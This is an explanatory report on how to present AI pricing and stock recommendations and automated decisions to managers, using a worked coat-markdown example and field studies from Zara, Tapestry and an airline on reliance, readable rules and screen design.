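# Presenting AI recommendations and automated decisions to managers: interfaces, explanations and notices

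## What an AI decision system does and what a manager needs to know about it

An AI decision system is software that uses business data to choose an action, such as setting a price, ordering stock, deciding on a loan or drawing up a staff rota. Some systems propose the action for a manager to accept, change or reject, while others carry it out themselves. Companies have used such software for decades, mostly calling it decision support systems. It goes further than ordinary reporting and forecasting, which don't recommend what to do. The survey *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (2024) separates predictive analytics, which uses the past to anticipate the future, from prescriptive analytics, which finds and suggests the best option. For example, a predictive system might forecast that coat sales will slow next month, while a prescriptive system might recommend keeping the coats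 at €80, based on both the forecast and what the company wants.

The manager who receives an AI system's recommendations has seldom built the system and usually cannot redo its calculations. They learn about it from a screen, from any explanation that comes with a recommendation, and from messages about what the system has done on its own.

### The coat example

The running example in this report is a hypothetical retail chain. Its system recommends weekly markdowns (price cuts on seasonal goods) to managers and automatically places replenishment orders, which refill the shelves. The chain has 1,000 coats priced at €80 and six weeks left to sell them. Any coat left after that is worth €10. The system compares two prices for the coats.

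| | Hold at €80 | Cut to €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Coats sold | 700 | 900 |
| Income from sales | €56,000 | €54,000 |
| Coats left over | 300 | 100 |
| Value of leftovers | €3,000 | €1,000 |
| Total | €59,000 | €55,000 |

So the system advises holding the price. This looks wrong to a manager who watches stock, because it leaves three times as many coats unsold. Cutting the price would sell 200 more coats, each bringing in €50 more than it would as a leftover, for a gain of €10,000. But it would also give up €20 on each of the 700 coats that would have sold anyway, for a loss of €14,000. What the chain paid for the coats doesn't affect the comparison, since that money is already spent under either price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of managers at the fashion retailer Zara who watched stock more than revenue, notes that leaving some stock unsold can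 be the best plan.

### From data to action

Real systems take more steps to reach such a recommendation. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe one they built with Zara's pricing team. It starts with sales and stock data, and extracting these from Zara's databases took longer than any other step. A forecasting model then estimates how fast each article would sell at each possible price, based on its recent rate of sale and remaining stock (articles sell more slowly when sizes are missing).

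To pick a price, the system needs an objective as well as a forecast. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise. Zara's objective was the income from sales over the remaining weeks plus the income from liquidating what was left, the same sum as in the coat table. The system also needs constraints, which limit what it may propose. At Zara, a clearance price could never go back up, articles that had come to share a price had to be priced the same from then on, and each product group could have only a limited number of different prices at once.

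An optimiser, a program that searches the permitted actions for the one with the best score, then ran overnight. A typical problem covered one product group in one country, with up to 12 prices, 15 clusters of articles and 8 weeks, and took a few minutes to solve. The optimiser planned the whole remaining season, but Zara acted only on the current week's prices and ran everything again when new sales figures came in. A recommendation to hold a price therefore applies only to the current week. The coat table simplifies this by comparing two prices for all six weeks. To execute a price change, store staff found the garments and stuck new labels on them. In a field experiment in Belgium and Ireland, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6% over the manual one.

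Current systems follow the same sequence with newer components. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño et al., 2026) describes a tool that forecasts demand for each promotion and then assembles a calendar of promotions for a retailer. Its objective is revenue for both PepsiCo and the retailer. Its constraints include minimum gaps between offers, so that shoppers do not stock up and then stay away. The retailer runs the promotions and can negotiate its way out of any that it cannot or will not run.

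A manager can intervene at almost any point on this path. They can correct a stock count, or adjust the forecast for an event missing from the data. They can ask for a new constraint. For example, if the chain allows at most 100 leftover coats, the system will recommend €60, and the table shows that this limit costs €4,000. They can change the objective, though someone more senior normally decides that. Or they can change none of these and override the system, replacing its action with another. An override is quick and needs no technical help, but it fixes only one decision, so a wrong stock count will still be wrong next Monday.

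### Recommendations and automated decisions

A recommendation is an action that the system proposes and a manager accepts, changes or rejects. An automated decision is an action that the system carries out without a person approving it first. Caro and Gallien write that Zara had always envisioned its model as "a support tool rather than an automated decision maker", and the pricing committee and country managers still made the final decisions on prices. In the example chain, the coat markdown is a recommendation and the replenishment order is an automated decision.

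A manager can tell a recommendation from an automated decision by asking what happens if they do nothing. A price markdown that goes live on Monday unless somebody objects is an automated decision by this test, even if it appeared on screen as "recommended" on Friday. One well-known scale divides the range from pure advice to full automation into ten levels.

Automation saves managers' attention, which matters when there are thousands of small orders to place, but it also lets errors reach customers before anyone has checked them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing algorithms that tracked competitors and priced a textbook at $23 million, and a separate failure that put thousands of products on sale at £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Recommendations and automated decisions can also interact. If a manager overrides a recommendation and cuts the price of a product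 the chain restocks, sales speed up, and the automated replenishment system may order more of it.

### Policies that managers can and cannot read

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. People may have written the policy, or the system may have learned it from data. A policy is interpretable if a manager can read its steps and apply them by hand. For the coats, one such policy is to cut the price if, at the current rate of sale, the stock will outlast the season. At €80 the chain expects to sell about 117 coats a week, so 1,000 coats would last more than eight weeks. Only six weeks remain, so under this rule the chain should cut the price. A manager can check this with a calculator. But on the chain's own forecast, cutting the price is the worse choice by €4,000, because the rule doesn't account for how a cut changes the income from each coat. An interpretable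 policy need not have this fault. A manager could just as easily work through a rule that compared the two totals in the table.

A black box is a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from data to action. The forecasting model in PepsiCo's promotion tool, for example, adds together many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and no planner is going to trace a sales figure back through them. But some parts of a system are usually easier to follow than others. The same tool's objective and constraints would fit on a sheet of paper in ordinary language, and a manager could dispute them line by line without understanding the forecast.

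Where the policy is hard to understand, companies add explanations. An explanation is information given to a person about why the system chose an action, or what would have changed that choice. A faithful explanation describes what produced the action. "Holding brings in €4,000 more, because a cut would sell only 200 extra coats" is faithful to the coat calculation. "Coats are popular this season" may be true and may reassure the manager, but it doesn't explain the recommendation if the system didn't use popularity.

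### Following too much and following too little

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. If the forecast for the coats is sound and the manager cuts the price to €60 anyway, underreliance costs the chain €4,000. Now suppose a shop across the street has begun a closing-down sale that is not in the data, so that only 500 coats would sell at €80 and 800 at €60. Holding the price would bring in €45,000 and cutting it would bring in €50,000, so a manager who holds because the system recommended it has overrelied, at a cost of €5,000.

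Companies more often track adherence, the share of recommendations that managers follow, whether or not the recommendations are right. Adherence is easy to track because a company only has to compare the recommended price with the final one. During Zara's winter 2010 clearance, it was 61.0% in countries where the company owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Those figures do not measure how many of the departures were mistakes, or even how often the system changed a manager's mind. As Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, a manager who confirms the recommended price may already have had it in mind.

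*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how little adherence pins down. Take a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Over 300 yes-or-no decisions the system is wrong in 100, and people override it in 100. If the overrides land exactly on the errors, all 300 final decisions are right. If every override lands on a correct recommendation, people follow all 100 errors and spoil 100 good answers, and only 100 decisions come out right. Adherence is identical, and accuracy is anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. (With prices the top of that range is harder to reach, since a manager who correctly rejects €80 still has to find a better number.)

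*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the probability that a person follows a recommendation from the person's ability to tell one situation from another. An interface that makes acceptance easier will raise that probability but may not improve the person's ability to distinguish situations. The warning signs of excessive reliance in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) include an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. In the worst case just described, the overall acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, so the first sign is absent. The second sign appears when acceptance is measured separately for right and wrong recommendations, because people accepted every wrong recommendation and half of the right ones.

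*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found several definitions of overreliance in use. This report uses the traditional one, under which anyone who ends up with the system's wrong answer has overrelied. A narrower definition from 2023 counts only people who first had the right answer and then gave it up. It isolates the system's influence better, but it requires a record of what each person thought before seeing the recommendation. Zara's pilot nearly had such a record, because staff kept drawing up their own price lists without seeing the model's.

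The two errors need not be equally common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. Unlike those questions, a markdown has no answer key. The chain sees how its coats sold at €80 but never learns how the same coats would have sold at €60. A "wrong" business decision therefore has to mean a poor choice given what the company could have known that day, which is harder to establish than a disappointing result.

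### The questions a manager asks

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes the planners at Microsoft who oversee shipping servers to data centres. An optimiser produces the plan, and the planners have to confirm that it meets business needs. They know the business but are not necessarily experts in optimisation. When they could not see the reason for a decision, they asked the engineers, often over several rounds, and a satisfactory answer could take days. Many of their questions were about alternatives, such as what it would cost to install some equipment a week earlier.

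*Questioning the AI* (2020), by Liao and colleagues, points to similar concerns, though less directly. It used interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM to compile a bank of questions that users ask AI systems, including why, why not, what if and how well the system performs. The list is second-hand because the interviewees were reporting on their users. For a manager considering a recommendation, the questions come down to five: what should I do, why, how sure is it, what if I disagree, and what has it already done?

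A manager who asks "what should I do" needs an action specific enough to carry out, such as setting a given price on particular coats this week. The manager also needs to know why, partly because the reason determines what to do next. One of the IBM interviewees worked on a supply-chain tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know the cause of a delay to decide whether to act, because nothing would help if the cause was the weather, but a quick phone call might shorten the delay if it was something small.

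Average forecast error can be a poor answer to a manager who asks "How sure is it?" Zara's weekly sales forecasts in the pilot were off by about 24% on average, and Caro and Gallien report that forecast error initially took up most of the attention at pricing meetings. Yet even an error that large may not change the decision. If coat sales come in 24% below the forecast at both prices, the chain sells 532 coats at €80 or 684 at €60, and holding the price still brings in more, €47,240 against €44,200. The choice depends on how strongly customers respond to the cut. Cutting pays only if it raises sales by more than 40%, and the forecast increase is 29%. A manager with experience of coats may well have a view on that response, but is much less likely to have one on an average error of 24%.

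A manager who asks "What if I disagree?" needs to know whether they can override the recommendation and what happens if they do. Zara's managers could change a price and see the system recompute the expected revenue. An override is useful when the manager has information the system lacks, such as knowing about the closing-down sale. A manager who wants the floor space for the spring collection disagrees with the system's objective, which gives space no value. In the coat example, cutting the price would become the better choice only if an unsold coat cost the chain more than €10 to get rid of, instead of being worth €10. If space is that scarce, somebody should change the objective, or managers will override the same recommendation every week. Where clearance prices cannot rise again, as at Zara, a cut is permanent, but a manager who holds the price can still cut it the next Monday.

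The last question arises because some actions never come up for approval. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians use an AI image-search tool and found that they were confused when it acted without their input. The art historians also asked who was responsible for such actions, and the study added a question about how updates had affected the system. A manager whose budget pays for stock has more at stake but lacks the same kind of information. Notices and decision records can provide it. A notice is a message telling a manager that an automated decision has been or will be made. A decision record is the stored account of one decision: the data, the version of the policy, the output, what the person saw and what they did. When a replenishment order goes out overnight, the notice lets the manager know in time to stop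 or amend it, and the record lets them find out afterwards why the system ordered that amount.

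## Whether to use rules a manager can read or a black-box model

Before designing anything else, a company should decide whether its policy will be rules that managers can read or a black-box model, because this limits what a screen can show. If the policy is a short list of rules, the screen can display the rule that applied, which is automatically a faithful explanation. If the policy is a black box, someone has to produce a separate explanation and check that it describes what the model did.

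### A markdown rule for the coats

Here is a complete markdown policy:

*If three weeks or fewer remain and forecast leftovers exceed 20% of stock, cut the price by 25%. Otherwise hold.*

The coats have six weeks left, so under this rule the price stays at €80, as it did with the optimiser. If they sell at an even pace, then after three weeks the chain has sold 350 coats, has 650 left and still expects to end the season with 300. Both conditions now hold, so the price drops to €60. At that price the chain sells 150 coats a week, finishes with 200 left over and takes €57,000 in total, compared with €59,000 if it had kept the price at €80.

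A manager with a calculator can therefore find out now that the rule, though right today, will give the wrong answer in three weeks. Reading the rule also shows that "20%" is ambiguous, since it could mean 20% of the original 1,000 coats, which is 200, or 20% of the 650 still in the shops, which is 130. The number of coats expected to be left over exceeds both figures. If it were 150, though, the price would fall under one reading but not the other, so the chain has to decide which it means before a programmer chooses one by accident.

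The rule is also less transparent than it looks, because "forecast leftovers" comes from a forecasting model that may itself be a black box. A manager can follow how 300 leftovers lead to a price cut, but not where the 300 came from. A more accurate rule has the same weakness. Cutting the coats from €80 to €60 pays only if it raises sales by more than 40%, so the chain could use the rule "cut if forecast sales at €60 are more than 1.4 times forecast sales at €80". This rule is just as short and makes the right decision about the coats every week, but it depends even more on the forecast.

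### How a program learns such rules

People can write rules like these from experience, and a program can learn them from data. The rules usually take one of three similar forms: a decision tree, a rule list or a scorecard. A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, read from the top until one fits. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and otherwise predicts no arrest. A scorecard adds up points. The chain might give one point if three weeks or fewer remain, one if forecast leftovers exceed 20% and one if last week's sales fell short of the forecast, and cut the price if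 the total is at least two. A decision tree would need several branches to express the same policy.

Learning a policy is harder than learning to predict, because past sales don't show what would have happened at prices the company didn't charge. The company also didn't set its old prices at random, which makes the problem worse.

Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, dealt with both problems at a large airline that wanted better prices for upgrades to premium seats. They trained a model on about 43 million past transactions to estimate how likely a customer was to buy an upgrade at each price on a grid of typically 10 to 25 prices. The airline had tended to charge more where it expected strong demand, so a naive model could have estimated that higher prices make customers more likely to buy. To correct for this, they added a second model of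 how likely the airline had been to charge each price in each situation. The combined estimate is sound if either model is right, provided the data include whatever the airline based its old prices on. That condition may not hold at a retail chain where managers cut prices because of what they see in the shop.

Multiplying each price by the estimated chance of a sale gives an expected revenue for every booking at every price. A second program then looks for the best set of rules. In symbols, it chooses the policy τ, from all the trees the company permits, that maximises

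Σᵢ g(i, τ(xᵢ))

where xᵢ describes booking i, τ(xᵢ) is the price the policy assigns to it, and g(i, t) is the expected revenue from charging that booking the price t. There are far too many possible rules to list, so the program generates promising ones as it goes and keeps a set that doesn't overlap. The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market. It also imposed business constraints, for example that two one-way upgrades must not undercut a round trip. A typical rule sets the first-class upgrade at $650 for a given pair of airports if the customer bought the ticket within seven days of departure and the flight leaves on a weekday before 11 a.m.

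In this arrangement, the black-box model helps choose the rules, but the rules alone set the price. In a 17-week pilot covering 12 markets, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% above a benchmark built from 30 comparison markets, and nearly all of the gain came after the first six weeks. The rules replaced the airline's older, flatter prices, so the pilot is good evidence that readable rules can make money but doesn't show how much more a black box would have made.

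### What readability costs

To measure that cost, a company has to take the best readable policy and the best black box it can find, and compare them on data that wasn't used to build either. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) does this with records from a retailer, mainly of electronics, that had mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. The only decision is whether to mail a customer the coupon. Zhang learned the policies on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest. Because the mailing was random, one can estimate what any policy would have earned by taking the customers who happened to get the treatment it would have given them, and weighting up their profits to represent everyone.

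Zhang's readable policies were single sentences made of conditions joined by words such as "and" and "or". There can be hundreds of millions of possible three-condition sentences, so instead of checking them all, the program found the best single condition, kept it, looked for the best second condition to add, and so on. The resulting policy was to mail customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the last two years but did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

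| Policy | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Best black box (a neural network) | $3.03 |
| Three-condition sentence, learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Another standard black box (a causal forest) | $2.78 |
| Three-condition sentence, fitted to the best black box | $2.59 |
| Coupon to everyone | $2.42 |

The one-sentence rule earned 7.5% less than the neural network, though Zhang could no longer distinguish the gap statistically from zero once the rule had more than three conditions. The result depends heavily on which black-box model the company would otherwise have used, since the rule appears to earn no less than the causal forest.

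The fourth row is a warning about building a black-box model first and then reducing it to a few rules. Rules fitted this way are scored on how closely they match the black box, including its mistakes, whereas rules learned directly from the data are scored on how much money they make.

The network and the three-condition sentence were close in profit, and each selected about 18% of customers to mail, but only about a third of those customers were the same people. If a company used the network and showed managers the sentence as its explanation, the explanation would be wrong for about two-thirds of the customers the network picked.

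I don't expect the 7.5% figure to hold for markdowns, which involve many prices and stock that runs down. Zhang expects black-box models to have a larger advantage where customers differ more or the data are richer.

 

The choice of baseline can also mislead in the other direction. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tested ways to price a publisher's articles. On unseen data, a learned pricing tree earned 65% more than a single price and 40% more than prices based on the publisher's own eight editorial categories. These comparisons don't show how a black-box model would have done, but they do suggest that an organisation's existing categories may be a poor basis for pricing.

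### What managers gain from reading the policy

A manager who knows the coat rule can predict in week one that a price cut will come three weeks before the season ends, and so has time to book staff for relabelling or to object.

The manager can also see the rule's objective. The rule uses unsold stock and time but not revenue, so it is meant to clear stock. If the chain wants revenue, somebody reading the rule can point out that the objective is wrong. A black box trained to clear stock would mark down the same coats, but the mistake would be much harder to find.

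Missing information is also easier to notice in a readable rule. No condition in the rule refers to competitors, so a closing-down sale across the street can affect the price only through the forecast, and the manager only has to ask whether the forecast accounts for it. With a model that has hundreds of inputs, the manager may not know whether it already accounts for the sale, and may adjust for it a second time.

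Finally, staff may have to justify a decision to the people it affects. Zhang gives the example of two customers at a checkout, only one of whom gets 20% off. The sales representative can hardly tell the other that excluding them maximised profit. For staff to be able to defend a policy, Zhang says, the explanation must be the whole policy and short enough to say in conversation, which Zhang puts at five conditions or fewer. The airline's 50 rules per market are too many to meet that standard. An analyst can look up why one seat costs $650 but cannot hold the whole policy in mind, so readable rules help less with predicting the system as the list grows. Even so, Drissi and colleagues report that analysts could inspect and adjust the rules, and they credit this with easing adoption, although they had no black-box pilot for comparison.

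Readable rules have drawbacks besides lost profit. Zhang notes that competitors can learn from a policy that a company discloses. Shoppers can learn from it too, and anyone who works out that coat prices drop by a quarter three weeks before the season ends will wait to buy. A chain can limit this by showing the rule only to managers.

These benefits depend on how managers use what they read, and the experimental evidence on that is less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at catching its sizeable mistakes. They suggest in the abstract, reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, that information overload may be the cause. Interpretability had no significant effect on trust in the paid experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton's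 *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust*.

### The Tapestry study

The most relevant field evidence comes from Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach and Kate Spade, where allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues ran an experiment there with two models, one readable and one not (*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, 2022). Allocators made half of their decisions with each model, according to Brown's account published by MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

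The readable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The black box was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and other information such as promotions and holidays. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the black box and performed better with it. Where the two models were about equally good, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

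To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two developers. When the readable model produced a surprising number, allocators went through its reasoning, came up with a story about what had gone wrong, and changed the number. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. They could not troubleshoot the black box in this way. They were also reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, an effect the researchers call "social proofing".

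The models' inputs, and not just their readability, may explain why allocators overrode the readable model more. Suppose a store sells 10 bags a week for two weeks and then 40 during a promotion. An evenly weighted three-week average is 20, but an allocator who knows that the promotion is over is right to override it and send 10. The black box already had promotion data, so its users had less to correct, and some of the extra overriding of the readable model may have been sensible.

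That cannot be the full explanation, because overruling the readable model made results worse. But two models can be equally accurate on average and make their errors in different places. If people can see that a model does not account for holidays, they may learn to distrust it and keep correcting it in ordinary weeks, when it works well. If so, the remedy would be to give the readable model better inputs.

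The effect of peer involvement is even harder to isolate, because the researchers attribute the result to peers' work on the black box combined with allocators' inability to interrogate it. Interviews can show that colleagues' involvement mattered to allocators, but not how much of the difference it explains. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same model, show its workings to a random half, and independently tell a random half that colleagues had tested it.

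The Tapestry result is therefore strong evidence that a black-box model with good inputs, backed by its users' colleagues, can beat a crude readable model in practice, but much weaker evidence that hiding how a given model works improves decisions. The study does not seem to have been published in a journal. Tim DeStefano's profile at Georgetown University lists only the working paper, and the university has announced a *Harvard Business Review* article based on it.

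### When people decline to look

Tapestry's allocators looked into the readable model too eagerly. In another experiment, many people who could have seen an AI's reasons chose not to.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 people recruited online, half of whom would earn more if the borrowers repaid. Participants considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that roughly 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

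Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the AI's prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation. In one condition, which drew attention to auditing for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-white or female, and people who learned this were more likely to override it. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap between the pay groups almost disappeared, so the extra avoidance had little to do with the effort of reading. People whose pay favoured the AI's advice preferred not to learn something that would make the advice uncomfortable to follow.

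Discrimination is not an issue with coats, and a busy manager may skip an explanation just to save time. But the effect of pay could still apply, because a manager who gets a bonus for clearing stock has a reason not to open an explanation that shows how much revenue the clearance costs.

Chan's second experiment removed the fairness issue. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had based the label on the gap, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter explained this reasoning to them, in which case it increased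 by 23.7%.

The manager who knows about the closing-down sale is in the same position. That knowledge is most useful if the manager also knows what the forecast took into account, but Chan's result suggests that many managers will not think to ask. Low demand for explanations is therefore not proof that managers don't need them. A readable rule may help because it can appear in the recommendation itself, so managers don't have to open a separate explanation, though Chan did not test this.

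### When each choice is defensible

A company should compare the two kinds of policy as managers will use them, including overrides. Suppose a black box earns €2,000 more per product than a readable rule when managers follow both, and each override of the black box costs €4,000 on average. If managers override the black box on half of the products and never override the rule, the overrides cancel the black box's advantage. At Tapestry, managers overrode the readable model more, so a company cannot assume which policy its managers will override more and has to try both.

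Readable rules are the better choice when the measured performance gap between them and a black-box model is small, or when the company has too little data to measure it. They also suit decisions where managers regularly know things that the data lack, and cases where the company is unsure of its objective, because people can then see a mistake in it. Sometimes an outside system requires rules, as when the airline had to publish its upgrade prices through an industry system that accepts only rules built from a limited set of attributes. These reasons don't justify a crude rule such as a three-week average, because a rule that accounts for promotions is also easy to read. Colleagues can help test both readable rules and black-box models.

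A black box is defensible when it clearly outperforms readable rules on unseen data, when the decisions are many and small, and when mistakes show up quickly and cost little to reverse. The chain's nightly replenishment orders fit these conditions better than its markdowns, because a price cut is hard to take back. But a black box can be worth using for markdowns too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a markdown season for 500 luxury items in which prices were set by reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions bring the best results over time. Its profit measure stayed positive, while that of the manual benchmark, which cut prices below cost to move stock, turned negative. A company that chooses a black box can let managers run it on their own cases to learn how it behaves.

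The choice can be made separately for each part of a system. The same survey describes a Chinese budget hotel group, with about two thousand hotels, where reinforcement learning sets only the average discount, a number managers already think about. A conventional optimiser, which the company already trusted, then works out the detailed allocation. The coat chain could instead use a black-box model for the forecast and write the 40% test as a rule. A manager who disagreed with a recommendation would then have one number to dispute, the forecast of how many more coats would sell at €60.

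## What the recommendation screen should show

Whether a price comes from a readable rule or a black box, the manager meets it on a screen and may have only minutes to deal with it. The screen needs to show the action, the best alternative, what each would achieve in units the manager already uses, and a figure to compare those results with. It also needs the range of likely outcomes, the deadline and the controls. For the coats, it could look like this:

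| Element | Coat screen |
|---|---|
| Action | Hold at €80 this week |
| Best alternative | Cut to €60 |
| Objective | Holding brings in €59,000 and cutting €55,000, so holding gains €4,000 |
| Effect on stock | Holding leaves 300 coats unsold and cutting leaves 100 |
| Reference point | Holding recovers 74% of full-price value and cutting 69%. Last year's coats recovered 70% |
| Likely range | Holding ends up between €8,500 ahead of cutting and €500 behind |
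| Deadline | Monday noon. With no answer, the price stays at €80 |
| Controls | Hold / Cut to €60 / Try another price / Correct the data |

Last year's 70% and the likely range are inventions for the example. A one-line reason for the recommendation would also go on this screen.

### The action and the alternative

Advice to hold a price is easy to overlook, because following it changes nothing in the shop. At Zara in winter 2010, the system's median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20%. The screen should therefore show "hold" as an action, with its value, in the same type size as a price cut.

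The alternative should be the best action that the manager would seriously consider, which may not be the optimiser's second choice. If the chain allowed any price, the optimiser might rank €80 first and €79 second, but comparing those two wouldn't help a manager who is worried about stock and thinking of €60. Managers can also use the size of the gain to decide which disagreements deserve their time. In Zara's pilot, Caro and Gallien found that the model's price was often just one step above or below the price staff had picked by hand.

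The screen should show the 200 extra unsold coats beside the €4,000. The manager will see those coats on the rails anyway, and leaving them out would make the recommendation look like a sales pitch. Showing both figures also lets a manager who needs the floor space say what that space is worth.

### How Zara's screen kept attention on stock

Before Zara had its pricing system, its country managers used weekly reports on stock and sales to set clearance prices. The reports showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current sales rate and what share of the original stock had sold, which Zara called "success". Managers usually aimed for 90% or more. The coats would miss that target at their current price, because only 70% of them would sell. Cutting the price to €60 would sell exactly 90%.

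After the pilot, which raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, Zara extended the new system to other countries. It expected managers to follow the system willingly, since their pay rose with the revenue they generated. But the company had modelled the new screen on the old reports, so the stock measures remained prominent. In winter 2010, managers followed the system's recommendations in only 61.0% of cases where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. When they departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. Franchise managers priced below the recommendation in 38.5% of cases and above it in 15.1%.

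Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tested whether stock levels explained these departures. Each extra week that a product would take to sell out raised the chance of a departure by about one percentage point, in both kinds of country. This is consistent with managers continuing to use their old rule, though the researchers accept that field data cannot prove what managers were thinking. Some may have wanted the space for the new collection.

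Zara then changed the screen twice. From summer 2011, it showed the measure that the system was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the opening stock would have fetched at regular prices. On this measure, the coats would finish at 74% if the chain held the price and 69% if it cut the price. From summer 2012, the screen also showed the manager's own figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year, as a reference point.

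Showing the revenue measure alone had no significant effect on franchise adherence. After Zara added last year's value, adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points from its starting level of 46.4%. It rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least, and by 5.5 points among the next-lowest quarter. It did not change among the second-highest quarter, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed the system most.

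A likely explanation is that a manager cannot tell whether 74 is good without seeing that last year's figure was 70. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also considered whether the new screen had merely reminded franchises that the system existed, but they rejected this explanation because the first change would have been just as good a reminder.

### How far the Zara comparison can be trusted

Zara gave each change to all its managers at once, so no group kept the old screen for comparison. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in own-store adherence from the change in franchise adherence over the same period. For example, if adherence rose by 12 points in franchises and 2.5 points in own-store countries, the estimated effect of the new screen would be 9.5 points. They used own-store managers as the comparison group because those managers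 had helped to improve the interface and franchise managers had not.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as an easy season, but not anything that affected franchises alone, such as new staff or pressure from headquarters. Franchises also started lower and may have been catching up anyway, although the analysis adjusts for how many campaigns each country had used the system. Own-store managers received the new screen too, and if it raised their adherence, the method understates the effect. Without random assignment, the 9.5 points are suggestive evidence that the reference point worked.

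The differences between the quarters need extra caution because adherence that is unusually low or high in one season tends to be closer to average in the next, whatever the screen shows. This cannot explain the average rise, but it may exaggerate how much the reference point helped the managers who had followed recommendations least.

Higher adherence helps only if the recommendations are good, and the pilot suggests that on average they were. Zara's revenue measure was also higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but other factors could explain the increase over those three years. Average adherence stayed below 70% even after both changes.

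The coat screen goes further than the one Zara tested, which showed managers how their season was going but not which price to choose this week. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a business-school summary of the study, advises companies to show the forecasts for different actions side by side. The advice is sensible, but Zara's managers could already enter their own price and see the new revenue forecast, and they still often departed from the recommendations. A side-by-side comparison saves them from entering prices themselves, but it may not change their minds.

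A company can also steer managers through its choice of reference point. If last year's coats had recovered 65%, both prices would look like an improvement, and a manager might feel free to cut the price even though holding it would bring in €4,000 more. A reference point helps managers read the scale, but the company should set it by a fixed rule, such as always using the same week last year, rather than pick whichever comparison favours the recommendation.

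### The range of likely outcomes

The usual way to show a forecast's uncertainty is a band around the predicted value. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such bands with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. Participants used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to decide which shifts needed changing. One version of the screen had no band, another added a shaded 95% prediction interval (a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time), and the third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

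On all three screens, participants were good at spotting the days that needed action, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days. They were poor at reading the bands, although an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When asked which days had the most certain forecast of care needs, they scored 0.38 with the band and 0.28 with the band and the history.

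The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence on the doubtful days would be useful, but participants often could not tell which days were doubtful. Adding past performance raised confidence to 4.4, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 16. Participants also saw that version last, after more practice.

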